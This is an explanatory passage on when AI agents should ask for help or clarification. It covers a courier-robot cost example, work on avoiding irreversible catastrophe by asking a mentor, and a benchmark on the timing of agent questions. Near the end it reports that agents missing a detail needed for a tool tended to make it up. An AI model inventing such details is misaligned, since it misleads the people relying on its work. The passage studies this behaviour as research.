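Nobody can measure exactly how bad it would be for the courier to arrive uncharged, but the decision to ask doesn't always depend much on that number. If the penalty for asking is 1, the upper limit for asking stays at 75% whether the penalty for a violation is 25, 50 or 100, because above that limit the robot charges anyway. The lower limit falls from 4.8% to 2.2% to 1%. The estimate of the violation penalty therefore matters most for requirements that the robot considers unlikely.

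Errors in the probabilities also matter most there. Suppose 5% of owners require charging but the robot's estimate is 1%. It goes straight to the goal without asking, and its true expected cost is 12.5, compared with 11.2 if it had asked. The average loss is small, but it falls entirely on the 5% of owners whose rule the robot breaks.

An agent can decide whether to ask without estimating probabilities by comparing the worst case of each option. If the courier charges unnecessarily, it loses 4 compared with the best plan, and if it wrongly goes direct, it loses 46. If it asks, it loses at most the penalty for the question, so it should ask whenever that penalty is below 4. This rule is simple to apply, but the courier would interrupt the owner even about a requirement that only one owner in a million has.

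### Violations that cannot be undone

A finite penalty also assumes that enough saved time can make up for any violation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption for mistakes that can't be repaired. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks accumulate. For example, a robot with an independent risk of 0.1% per trip has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips safely.

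They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The rate can fall to zero only under further assumptions, including that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again, and that the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite Littlestone dimension. The agent then does almost as well as the mentor, and the fraction of steps on which it asks approaches zero, though the total number of questions may keep growing.

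For temporal rules, similarity is a bigger obstacle than the simplicity condition, since every finite set of candidate specifications has a finite Littlestone dimension. The runs "G" and "h, g" look alike, but an owner who forbids hazards accepts one and rejects the other, so the measure of similarity would have to put such runs far apart.

Plaut and colleagues also criticise agents that rely on Bayesian probabilities, because the true model of the world must be among those the agent considers and updating the probabilities must be computationally feasible. Their own agent needs no prior, but it must know the class that the mentor's behaviour comes from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops the approach for actions with lasting effects. The agent acts by itself in situations close to ones it has already asked about and asks for help in unfamiliar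 ones, so there is no single moment at which it stops asking for good.

### Asking again on the way

The courier robot can leave before it has asked all its questions. If the charger is on a side road, the robot has until the turn-off to ask whether it must charge before reaching the goal, and it may learn on the way that the road is blocked and the question no longer matters. After the turn-off, it would have to drive back to change its plan. Once it has reached the goal without charging, the answer can't help with that trip.

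Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a bound. If a fraction *C* of the actions so far depended on the missing information, an answer keeps at most 1 − *C* of its original value. To measure the effect of timing, they removed one piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it to language-model agents from 2025 at a fixed point during the work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on their clearest benchmark, which involves using software tools.

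| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the task, while information about the data remains useful until about halfway. Their figures show a smaller difference, since most of the benefit of both kinds was gone by 30% of the way through. The groups were also small, so the drop below the baseline at 90% may be due to chance. But early answers clearly helped more than late ones for both kinds of information.

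When the agents could choose when to ask, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and the first question came about halfway through the task on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar results from other benchmarks. In one, ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. In another, agents that lacked a detail they needed to use a tool tended to make it up.
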